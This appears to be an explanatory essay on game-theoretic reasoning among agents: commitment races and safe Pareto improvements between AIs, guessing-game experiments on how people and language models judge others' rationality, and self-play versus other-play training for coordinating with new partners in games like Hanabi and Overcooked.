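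Agents that reason alike might avoid the problem. Two copies of the same agent playing a bargaining game could each conclude that the other would match any aggressive demand, and so make a moderate one. DiGiovanni replies that sharing a decision theory isn't enough. The agents would also have to model the situation in similar ways and notice similar evidence about each other, and agents with different training histories may not.

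Yudkowsky has also suggested a procedure for agents that disagree about what is fair. Each agent starts a list with the outcome it considers fair, perhaps 100 for each side. It then adds outcomes that are worse for both but lower its own payoff more than the other's, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The two lists should eventually share an outcome, and neither agent gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness. DiGiovanni accepts this if both agents take part. But an agent might refuse because it expects the other to demand more once the worst conflicts are ruled out.

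### Commitment races

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a *commitment race*, in which each agent hurries to commit itself before the other does, possibly before it has thought carefully about what to commit to. The game of Chicken shows why. These payoffs come from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*:

| | Bob: Dare | Bob: Swerve |
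|---|---|---|
| Ann: Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Ann: Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If Ann thinks Bob will swerve with probability *y*, she expects 14*y* − 9 from daring and 2*y* + 1 from swerving, so she dares when *y* is above 5/6. Suppose each is 95 per cent sure that the other will swerve. Each then expects 4.3 from daring and 2.9 from swerving, so both commit to daring and get −9.

They could not have avoided this by agreeing on a fixed outcome, because each would want at least 4.3 and no outcome gives them more than 6 in total.

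A race makes agents commit on weaker evidence. If Ann expects Bob to commit first unless she does, waiting is worth only 1 to her, so she commits whenever *y* is above about 0.71, instead of 0.83. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, transparency can make this worse, because an aggressive commitment is more attractive when others can see that it is genuine.

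Some optimists think that very capable agents needn't rush to commit, because they could be *updateless*. Such an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to earlier, and ignores later information that would weaken its bargaining position. This would protect it from a commitment it made only because it hadn't thought of a better one. But the information it ignores includes the other side's demand, so two updateless agents are still playing simultaneous Chicken. Each dares if it started out confident enough that the other would swerve.

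### When it is unclear whether anyone saw the first move

A first move normally gives an advantage only if the other player sees it. *Rationalizability and Observability* (Penta and Zuazo-Garin, 2018) shows that uncertainty about whether the other player sees it can be enough to give that advantage. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose one of three projects. If both choose the first, Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 2. If both choose the second, these payoffs are reversed. If both choose the third, each gets 1, and if they choose differently, both get 0.

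Suppose neither Ann nor Bob will see the other's choice, and both know this. But Bob thinks that Ann thinks everyone takes it for granted that he will see her choice. He therefore expects her to choose the first project, so he chooses it too. If Ann knows he thinks this, she also chooses it. The argument still works when the mistaken belief is further up, for instance in what Ann thinks Bob thinks Ann thinks, or many levels beyond that.

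Penta and Zuazo-Garin prove a general version for a class of games that includes this kind. Suppose everyone knows that Ann moves first and cannot see Bob's choice. As long as the players' higher-order beliefs leave open that Bob might see Ann's choice, common belief in rationality almost always selects the equilibrium she likes best. They cite experiments in which players who moved first tended to get their preferred equilibrium even though nobody saw their move. They don't claim that people work through all the levels.

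The result can help agents coordinate. If Ann thought Bob might see her choice in the stag hunt, she would have a reason to choose Stag, and similar reasoning leads both hunters to the better equilibrium. But in a commitment race, the agents may not know who moved first. If each agent's chain of beliefs implies that they have the advantage, Ann chooses the first project, Bob chooses the second, and both get nothing.

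### Safe Pareto improvements

Safe Pareto improvements don't change the agents' beliefs, but they reduce the harm when those beliefs clash. Players can accept such a change even if they disagree about how the original game would have gone, because it leaves nobody worse off whatever the original outcome would have been.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that want the same desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it or hold back, and by default each raises an army. If both demand the desert, they fight and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1.

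The countries can instead instruct their commissions to raise no armies and to treat a clash of demands as though it were still worth −3. The commissions then face the same decision as before and should make the same choices. Only the outcome of a clash changes, since it no longer leads to war and is now worth 1 to each country. Each country makes its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because an unarmed country would otherwise be open to invasion.

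The commissions must continue to treat a clash as seriously harmful. Suppose a crash in Ann and Bob's game of Chicken were less harmful, at −2 instead of −9, and the other payoffs stayed the same. Ann would then dare whenever *y* was above 0.6, so crashes might become more common.

It may be hard to verify that another country's commission fears a harmless clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore use promises that outsiders can check afterwards by watching what the players do. Their later paper applies a version of this to Chicken. Suppose Bob can also concede, which gives Ann 8 and him 0. He would never do this on his own, because swerving is always better for him. Ann and Bob promise to carry out a particular plan for each combination of "Dare" and "Swerve" they might write down. Each then writes one of the two words, and they reveal them together.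 If Ann writes "Dare" and Bob writes "Swerve", for example, he concedes and she pays him 3.

| What they write | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Both Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Ann Dare, Bob Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Ann Swerve, Bob Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so Ann still dares only when *y* is above 5/6. If each is 95 per cent sure the other will yield, both still write "Dare". Their beliefs are as wrong as before, but each loses 2 instead of 9.

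A safe improvement may not protect players from the consequences of a wrong belief. Without the option to concede, payments between Ann and Bob can't produce a safe improvement, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld bring in an outside investor. Ann and Bob promise that if both write "Dare", they will swerve and each pay the investor 12. An investor who thinks there is a 1 in 36 chance of both writing "Dare" would pay up to 2/3 in advance for this contract. At that price, each player gains 1/3 whatever happens, but one who has misjudged the other still ends up with about −8.7.

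### The beliefs these schemes still need

Safe Pareto improvements don't require an estimate of how likely a clash is, but they rest on assumptions about behaviour. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that players never choose strictly dominated actions, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and payoff scale. If one commission noticed that a clash was now harmless and became bolder, the other country might get 0 instead of 1.

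The players also have to settle on the same improvement. In the scheduling example, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program renegotiate by first working out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If the assistants would miss each other, and both programs accept the same better outcome, they switch to it. Ann and Bob could then both accept slot 3 and get 1 each. But Ann might prefer to renegotiate to slot 1 and Bob to slot 2, which brings back the original dispute.

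DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each program accept a set of outcomes, which can depend on the other program. They prove that each player then has no reason to hold out when it would get less than its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In the scheduling example this minimum is 1 for each player, so they avoid getting 0 but may get no more than they would from slot 3.

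The proof allows the players to be wrong about which programs they will meet, but each player must be certain that the other's program won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate, or for accepting the additional outcomes that secure the minimum. If Ann thought that Bob would demand more from a program that offered a fallback, she might rationally offer none.

The Center on Long-Term Risk now treats this as a serious open question. Its agenda says the published procedure needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which "invites exploitation". One remedy is *participation independence*, under which an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the scheme. But the other side has to verify what the agent would have demanded in a situation that didn't occur, which is harder than checking what it actually demanded.

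Another possible remedy is *surrogate goals*, which Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about something otherwise unimportant, such as not being sprayed with a water pistol, than about the agent's real goal. Someone who wants to threaten the successor then has reason to do so with the water pistol. If the successor refuses to give in and the threatener carries out the threat, little real harm results. Others might be able to verify the new goal directly, but the agent may need to adopt it before making any other commitments.

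### What would settle the dispute

The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it isn't confident enough to rely on that. It mainly worries that people or early AI systems will make crude commitments that rule out these improvements. For instance, developers might forbid an AI ever to change its values without human approval. The AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal in a crisis where nobody could be reached to approve it.

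Some of the disagreement is mathematical. The proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues assumes that agents commit simultaneously and can inspect each other exactly. The Center says its unpublished work suggests that the core argument doesn't depend on simultaneous commitment, but that this needs checking. If the guarantee held when one agent moved first and could see only roughly how the other would behave, the optimists' case would be much stronger.

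More options can also make agreement harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. When payments were allowed, a safe improvement existed substantially more often, but the players' interests also tended to conflict more over which improvement to choose, since payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

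Other parts of the dispute need experiments. The Center plans to test whether language models recommend irreversible commitments without looking for safer alternatives, and whether they suggest safe improvements when these would clearly help. So far it reports only the informal impression that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given substantial background material.

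A more direct test would pair separately built agents of increasing capability, let them commit before seeing each other's commitments, and count the clashes. If DiGiovanni's distinction is right, greater capability will help in the stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not necessarily in Chicken. If clashes also became rare in Chicken, even between agents with different training histories, that would be strong evidence for the optimists.

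Such a test would not show whether agents become good at bargaining before they can make binding commitments and have enough power for those commitments to matter. If they don't, the skilled bargainers that the optimistic argument describes may have to keep commitments made by less capable predecessors.

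## Do people and language models judge others' rationality correctly?

In the Traveler's Dilemma between two AI agents, the agent that reasoned through all seven rounds got 4 when it could have got 10, because its partner hadn't reasoned that way. How often such mistakes happen depends on how far other players reason and how far a player expects them to. Economists have studied this for thirty years with a simple guessing game, which researchers have now given to language models.

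### The guessing game

Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't be above 100, so two-thirds of it can't be above 67, and nobody has a reason to name a higher number. If nobody does, the average is at most 67 and two-thirds of it is at most 44. Repeating the argument lowers the limit to 30, then 20, and so on towards 0. If players aren't limited to whole numbers, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0.

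Naming 0 is a poor choice against people who don't follow the argument to its end. If the average is 36, the winning number is 24, so a player who names 0 misses it by 24.

*Level-k reasoning* describes players who reason only a limited number of steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and names any number, averaging 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level 0 and names two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is level 1 and names about 22. A level-*k* player names 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which approaches 0 as *k* grows. Apart from the small effect of her own number on the average, each player above level 0 responds optimally to her belief that all the others reason exactly one step less than she does. But that belief can't be true for everyone.

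### How far people reason

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play four rounds of a guessing game, seated too far apart to talk. The winner of each round got 20 German marks (about $13 at the time). In four of the groups, with 67 players in all, the target was two-thirds of the average guess. Their first-round average was 36.7, so the target was about 24.5.

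| Level of reasoning | Number named | Distance from 24.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 24.5 |

A player who reasoned without limit would have missed the best choice by almost as much as one who didn't reason at all. Nobody in these groups named 0. Nearly half of the players named a number close to level 1 or level 2, and at most a tenth reasoned beyond level 2. About a quarter named a number close to level 2, which was also close to the best choice, so they acted as if they had judged the others about right.

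Nagel also tested whether players started from 100, as the elimination argument does, and found that a starting point of 50 fitted their choices better. Players seem to have guessed what a typical person would choose and then reasoned a step or two further, rather than ruling out strategies one by one.

After each round, Nagel wrote all the numbers, the average and the winning number on the blackboard. In one group, the average fell from 36.4 to 26.5, 16.7 and finally 8.7. A player who took two-thirds of the first average would have chosen 24.3 in the second round, but the winning number was 17.7, because most of the others had lowered their numbers too. The first average was accurate, but it stopped being a good guide once players acted on it, which is a causal Goodhart effect. A player who took two-thirds of it twice would have chosen 16.2, which is 1.5 below the winning number.

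In most groups, the most common choice was close to this second step in every round. The players' numbers approached the equilibrium as they applied about the same amount of reasoning to a lower starting point. Nagel found no sign that they were reasoning more deeply. About 73 per cent of the changes that losing players made fitted a simpler rule, under which players who had gone too low relative to the previous average moved up relative to the next one, and those who had gone too high moved down.

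Experts also choose numbers above the equilibrium of 0. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2008 experiment by Brit Grosskopf and Rosemarie Nagel in which groups of 18 played the two-thirds game. First-year students averaged 29.3 and audiences at academic conferences averaged 19.0. The winning number at the conferences was about 12.7, so someone who chose 0 because they trusted the others to know the theory would have missed by almost 13.

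Some people also adjust their play to the opponents they expect to face. In experiments that Alekseenko and colleagues review, people who scored well on cognitive tests responded better to their opponents' ability, while those below a certain score did not adjust. In another experiment, 72 per cent of participants thought they could predict a game theorist better than a granny, and the same share preferred the game theorist as an opponent. These participants may have been right that rational behaviour is easier to predict, but the conference results suggest that game theorists don't always play the equilibrium.

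### When the penalty for overestimating is small

The guessing game has one winner, so a player who misses by 3 usually wins nothing, just like one who misses by 24. The Traveler's Dilemma shows more clearly how the amount a player loses by holding a wrong belief affects what people do. In Basu's original version, two travellers make claims from 2 to 100 and both receive the lower claim, but the one who made it gets a bonus *R* and the other loses a penalty *R*. The only equilibrium is for both to claim 2, whether *R* is large or small.

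Real players respond to the size of *R*. Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt studied this in laboratory experiments published in 1999. According to Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2025), a guide to running the game, claims can be far from the equilibrium when *R* is relatively low and converge to it when *R* is high.

A little uncertainty about the other traveller can explain this. Suppose Ann is choosing between claiming 99 and claiming 2. She thinks Bob will claim 100 with probability *q* and will otherwise reason all the way down to 2.

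| Ann's claim | Bob claims 100 | Bob claims 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 + *R* | 2 − *R* |
| 2 | 2 + *R* | 2 |

Claiming 99 gains her 97 in the first case and costs her *R* in the second, so it is better when *q* is above *R*/(97 + *R*). If *R* is 2, she should claim 99 even if she thinks there is only a 3 per cent chance that Bob will claim 100. If *R* is 50, that chance must be above 34 per cent. Ann may therefore change her claim when the penalty changes, even if her opinion of Bob's rationality stays the same.

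Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten little treasures of game theory and ten intuitive contradictions*, found the same pattern in many kinds of games that people played only once. In one version of each game, behaviour matched the equilibrium prediction. In another, with different payoffs, it clearly did not. They attribute the failures to unequal payoffs combined with "noisy introspection about others' decisions". So people who play an equilibrium in one version of a game may not have reasoned their way to it.

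Beliefs about the other player may not produce the whole effect. In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca changed each player's bonus and penalty separately. Changing only a player's own bonus and penalty had the same effect on claims as changing both players'. If players were thinking mainly about their opponent's incentives, the opponent's penalty should have mattered too, because a larger one gives the opponent more reason to claim less. A larger penalty for the opponent did lower claims when the player's own penalty was low. A player whose own penalty is high may simply want to avoid it, whatever she thinks of her opponent.

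### Language models as judges of people

A language model that negotiates or trades with people also needs an estimate of how rational they are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, measured this estimate using gambles rather than a game. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 to predict which of two gambles a person would choose, then compared the predictions with human choices in 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

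When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always chooses the gamble with the higher expected value. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Stronger models generally predicted more rational choices. The smallest model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.57 with the rule. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

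Part of the gap comes from the method. The researchers generally took one step-by-step answer per problem, so each prediction was entirely for one gamble, while people were often divided between the two. Someone who turns down a gamble with a higher expected value may also just dislike risk, which isn't irrational if payoffs measure everything a player cares about. A model that expects that person to take the gamble will still be wrong.

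People share some of this tendency when they interpret each other. In a second test, Liu and colleagues had the models rank 47 choices among sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with a ranking by people in an earlier experiment, and both were close to what one would infer if the chooser were rational. A designer who checks a model's view of people might therefore miss the error, because it would seem sensible to the designer too.

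These tests measure what a model expects of people, but nothing is at stake for the model. The gambles also don't require people to think about what anyone else will do. A model could be bad at predicting how people gamble and still correctly predict that most people name numbers well above 0 in the guessing game.

### Language models in the guessing game

Alekseenko and colleagues had five models play 16 versions of the guessing game from earlier human experiments. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, and each gave 50 answers in each version. The prompt described the opponents, for example as first-year economics students or as the audience at a game theory conference.

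The table shows average answers for four versions with 18 players. The winning numbers are calculated from the human averages, without the small effect of the model's own answer.

| Opponents and target | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, half the average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
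| Students, two-thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Conference audience, two-thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

The models usually named lower numbers than people did, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's press release, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, goes further, claiming that the models often end up "playing 'too smart' and losing". Alekseenko and colleagues didn't count wins or losses, and their averages don't support such a broad claim.

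The average human answer is always too high in this game, because the winning number is only a fraction of it. An answer below that average is therefore evidence of overrating people's rationality only if it is also below the winning number. Of the 20 model averages in the table, 11 are below the winning number and 9 are above it. In 16 of the 20 cases, the model's average is closer to the winning number than the human average is.

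Llama 4 Maverick does fit the press release's description. It named 2.8 on average against students, when about 24.5 would have won. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake against the first-year students and the conference audience, apparently expecting too little of them. But these averages don't show how often a model would have won, because to win it would have had to come closer to the target than all 17 people.

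All five models chose lower numbers against opponents they had reason to think were more sophisticated. The differences were largest when the models were told how opponents had scored on the cognitive reflection test, a short test of whether someone stops to correct a tempting wrong answer. In the two-thirds game, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 27.9 against low scorers and 8.5 against high scorers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 24.9 and 0.4. High scorers also chose lower numbers in the human experiment, so the models adjusted in the right direction. Gemini's average of 0.4 would be right only if high scorers almost always chose 0 or 1.

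These answers may not be beliefs about opponents, because the prompt also told the model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that names 22 against students may be predicting what students will do, or it may be acting as a student. The answers also depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers paraphrased it, GPT-4o mini's average against Nagel's students in the two-thirds game rose from 22.2 to 33.5. In a version set on a television show, Llama 4 Maverick named 0 every time in most of the 16 games.

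The two-player game requires no belief about the opponent. With only two numbers, two-thirds of their average is always closer to the lower one, so the lower number wins. Naming 0 can't lose, although it ties if the other player also names 0. According to Alekseenko and colleagues, only 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of conference audiences chose 0 in the 2008 experiment. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the models' explanations, and it found no mention that 0 was the best choice whatever the opponent did.

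In one explanation, GPT-4o mini started from students who name around 50, worked down through 33, and settled on 22. If its belief about the students is right, 22 wins and is one of many best responses. But 22 loses to anyone who names a lower number. The model gained nothing by relying on its belief, since 0 would also have beaten those students and been safe against everyone else.

### Do language models revise their beliefs?

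People in Nagel's experiment changed their numbers when they saw what the others had done, but Alekseenko and colleagues gave the models no such feedback. Teo (2026) looks for a similar adjustment in a repeated public goods game. The paper, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, is a working draft by one researcher and covers only the Qwen 2.5 family, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

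Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player. A contributor loses 0.6 on each token while the group gains 0.6, so a player who cares only about her own money should contribute nothing. Contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round in the human experiment that Teo used for comparison, but among the models they rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round on average, depending on model size.

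In a separate test, Teo told the models what the others contributed on average and asked for a reply. For each extra token from the others, the 32-billion-parameter model added between 0.47 and 0.70, depending on the randomness setting. People who cooperate conditionally typically add 0.5 to 0.7. Teo concludes that the larger model can respond to a belief it is given, but that the models don't update their beliefs during a game.

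The second half of that conclusion is less secure than the first, because each group consisted of copies of one model. If the copies contribute about the same amount every round, an agent that expects this to continue is right and has no reason to revise its belief. A better test would place the model among partners whose contributions fall and ask it to predict their contributions before each round.

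At four of the five randomness settings, the 32-billion-parameter model also kept contributing when the prompt announced the final round, although no later round remained in which its cooperation could be rewarded. This may be a limit of smaller models. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which models did stop cooperating in the last round.

Teo's single-round guessing game gives another reason to be cautious about inferring beliefs from choices. The 32-billion model named about 44.4 almost every time, which would have been about 20 too high in Nagel's game, as if it expected people to reason less than they did. The 3-billion model named about 0.9 when Teo stored its parameters with four-bit precision and about 44.5 with eight-bit precision. If we read these choices as levels of reasoning, rounding the parameters differently would by itself have greatly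 changed how rational the model took its opponents to be.

These studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. They also provide little evidence about how different models judge one another. Teo's groups contained only copies of the same model. Kang's repeated games did too, and the expectation of cooperation in those games came from the prompt. Alekseenko and colleagues ran no games between models, but they point to EconArena, a 2024 testing environment in which models can play the guessing game against each other.

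### What people expect of language models

People now also have to judge how rational language models are. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player, two-thirds guessing game for a £3 prize, once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the models, and the share who guessed 0 rose from 4 to 15 per cent.

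Of the 11 students who named 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to it. Four others expected the models to cooperate by naming 0 so that everyone would share the prize. Part of the overall difference may come from practice, since the students played against the models after several rounds against people. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which the human version of this game came first, the gap between the averages shrank to about 4 and was no longer statistically significant.

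The students who expected the models to name 0 were badly wrong, since both ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 named 50. The mistake didn't hurt their results, because with two players at 50, anyone who named a lower number won. If a student named 0, the average was 33.3 and the target, two-thirds of the average, was 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

A wrong belief is harmless when it leads to a choice that is still a good reply to what the others actually do. If the prize had depended on how close each student came to the target, naming 0 would have been a costly error. The result also depended on the models being weak players. If a student had named 0 and both models had named 20, the target would have been below 9 and 0 would still have won, but 0 would have lost in a larger group of people like Nagel's.

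### Wrong beliefs and poor replies

A bad result can come from a wrong belief or from a poor reply to a correct one. Most of these experiments show only the choice. A player in Nagel's game who named 33 may have expected the others to average 50 and correctly taken two-thirds of that, or she may have expected them to average 33 and forgotten to take two-thirds.

If a player also states her belief, one can separate the two errors. Let *s* be the strategy she chooses, *b* the best response to her stated belief, and *t* the best response to what the others really do. As before, u(*s*, *p*) is the actual payoff of *s*. Her total loss is then:

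u(*t*, *p*) − u(*s*, *p*) = [u(*t*, *p*) − u(*b*, *p*)] + [u(*b*, *p*) − u(*s*, *p*)]

The first bracket is the loss from holding the wrong belief, and the second is the loss from not choosing the best response to that belief. The second can be negative, because a worse response to a wrong belief may turn out better than the best one.

Barak and Costa-Gomes examined this for their human players. In one task, they told each student what the opponents in a nine-player game had chosen, and 59 of the 72 students gave the best reply. In another, each student predicted the choices of the 17 others in the session by spreading 17 tokens over ranges of numbers, and the predictions were compared with the student's own choice in the two-player, two-thirds game. Only 17 of the 72 had chosen consistently with their own predictions. Twelve of those had chosen 0, which is a best response to any belief in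 that game, so only five had made a different choice that was consistent with their predictions.

Most of the students could therefore find the best reply when they knew the opponents' choices, but few did so when they had to rely on their own uncertain predictions. The comparison is imperfect because the games had different numbers of players. The students also chose before stating their predictions, and may not have had such precise beliefs when they chose. Even so, it suggests that researchers who infer people's beliefs from their choices alone, as in level-k analyses of the guessing game, may often get those beliefs wrong.

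Each study of language models has only part of what such a test needs. Liu and colleagues collected the models' predictions but gave the models nothing to win by acting on them. Alekseenko and colleagues collected choices and explanations but no separate forecasts. Teo's test with a stated average isolates the reply, but it uses a public goods game, where a player who cares only about money should contribute nothing whatever the others do. The test therefore measures willingness to match others' contributions more than skill at best responding. To separate the errors, a researcher could ask a model for a full forecast of its opponents' numbers, have it choose a number, and score that number against both the forecast and the real choices.

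The difference affects what would help a player. Suppose a woman in Nagel's two-thirds game believes the others will average 50 but miscalculates and names 25. She comes within 0.5 of the winning number. If someone corrected her arithmetic but not her belief, she would name 33 and miss by almost 9.

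## Do trained agents cope with partners they have not met?

Many game-playing programs learn about other players only by practising, usually with copies of themselves. In this method, called *self-play*, a program controls every player, plays the game millions of times and adjusts its strategy to raise the score. In a cooperative game, the score measures how well a strategy works with a copy of itself. An agent trained this way acts as if it were certain that its partner will do exactly what it would do, which is true during training but false with any other partner.

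In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself, so any change to its strategy also changes its partner's, whereas Ann could change her own choice but not Bob's habits. The agent's score can rise because it has become better at the task, or because the copies have settled on signals that only they understand. Gains from these private signals disappear with a new partner. Researchers call the problem of cooperating with a new partner without time to adapt *zero-shot coordination*.

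Self-play has nevertheless produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small examples to explain why this success may not carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, a program that expects perfect play chooses a move worth 3 against the best reply, and gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, it heads for an outcome worth 8 to both players, but its partner makes a mistake and both get 1. Overrating the other player is profitable in one game and costly in the other. (An opponent that deliberately searches for weaknesses is more dangerous, as the attacks on KataGo showed.)

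### How much agents lose

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) measured the loss by repeating the same training several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Each run produced two players that had learned together. The researchers then paired the first player from each run with the second player from every run and entered each pair's average total reward in a grid, which they called a *joint policy correlation* matrix. Pairs that learned together lie on its diagonal. If *D* is the average on the diagonal and *O* the average elsewhere, the proportional loss from playing with a partner from another run is (*D* − *O*)/*D*.

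In laser tag, a player scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. In the other games, players collect apples or try to reach their destinations. The last column of the table gives the loss after a different kind of training.

| Game | Trained together | Trained separately | Loss | Loss after training with mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
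| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Collecting apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Reaching destinations | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | None |

Agents lost almost nothing when playing with new partners in the two games where each could do well without coordinating. In laser tag, the loss was greater on larger maps, because players saw a smaller part of the map and had to rely more on what they expected of each other.

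To reduce the loss, Lanctot and colleagues trained agents in ten levels, starting from random play. An agent at each level learned to respond to a mixture of strategies from its own and lower levels, in which every strategy kept a share above zero. On the largest map, this raised the average with strangers from 5.71 to 15.90 and lowered the average with familiar partners only from 20.15 to 18.72. But in the game of reaching destinations, where there was little loss to reduce, the average with strangers fell from about 106 to 91.

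Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test agents with people. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive the same reward. Some agents trained by self-play, and others trained alongside a program fitted to recordings of people playing together, so that it imitated them. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, gave each person one kind of agent as a partner, and had them play in five kitchens.

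Agents trained with the imitation of people earned significantly more than self-play agents. They did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these agents did less well where the imitation was a poor guide to human play, so their advantage depended on how accurate their belief was.

In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so an agent would wait there for soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on everyone circulating in one direction and kept colliding with people going the other way until the people gave up. Carroll and colleagues noticed that these agents became more specialised as training went on. We would expect this from a Goodhart effect, since the agent first learns to cook, which helps any partner, and later learns the habits of its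 copy.

The largest recorded losses come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. The team scores up to 25 by building five coloured piles in order, and normally gets zero if it makes three mistakes.

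Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents by the same self-play method, with different random seeds and neural network designs. The agents scored an average of 23.97 with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. One agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

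How far scores fall depends on how different the partners are. Hu and colleagues tested a published self-play agent, chosen because it played well with others. It averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seeds, but it too did badly with people. A good score with agents trained by the same program is therefore weak evidence that an agent will cope with a person.

### Other-play

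Agents trained by self-play can learn arbitrary conventions that separately trained agents don't share. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 for any of nine identical levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they score nothing. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because an agent playing with a copy of itself then scores 1. Two separately trained agents are likely to settle on different levers, so their average score is about 1/9, or 0.11. They would do far better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both tell apart from the rest.

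*Other-play* trains agents to make such choices:

1. The developer lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways to relabel it without changing how it works. In Hanabi these are the reorderings of the five colours. There are 120 of them, as Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) note in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*.
2. In each training game, the program gives each player a randomly chosen relabelling, so that a card that is blue to one player may be red to the other.
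3. The players learn to maximise their reward as usual.

Let J(*s*, *t*) be the payoff when one player uses strategy *s* and the other uses *t*. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest J(*s*, *t*). Other-play looks for the pair with the highest average of J(*s*, φ(*t*)), where φ is a relabelling drawn at random, such as a swap of colours. Under other-play, a convention such as "blue means discard" no longer helps, because the partner may see another colour. An agent trained with other-play in effect believes that its partner reasons as it does but may have broken every tie differently. Hu and colleagues prove that if two developers share no labels and one uses other-play, the other cannot do better with a different training rule.

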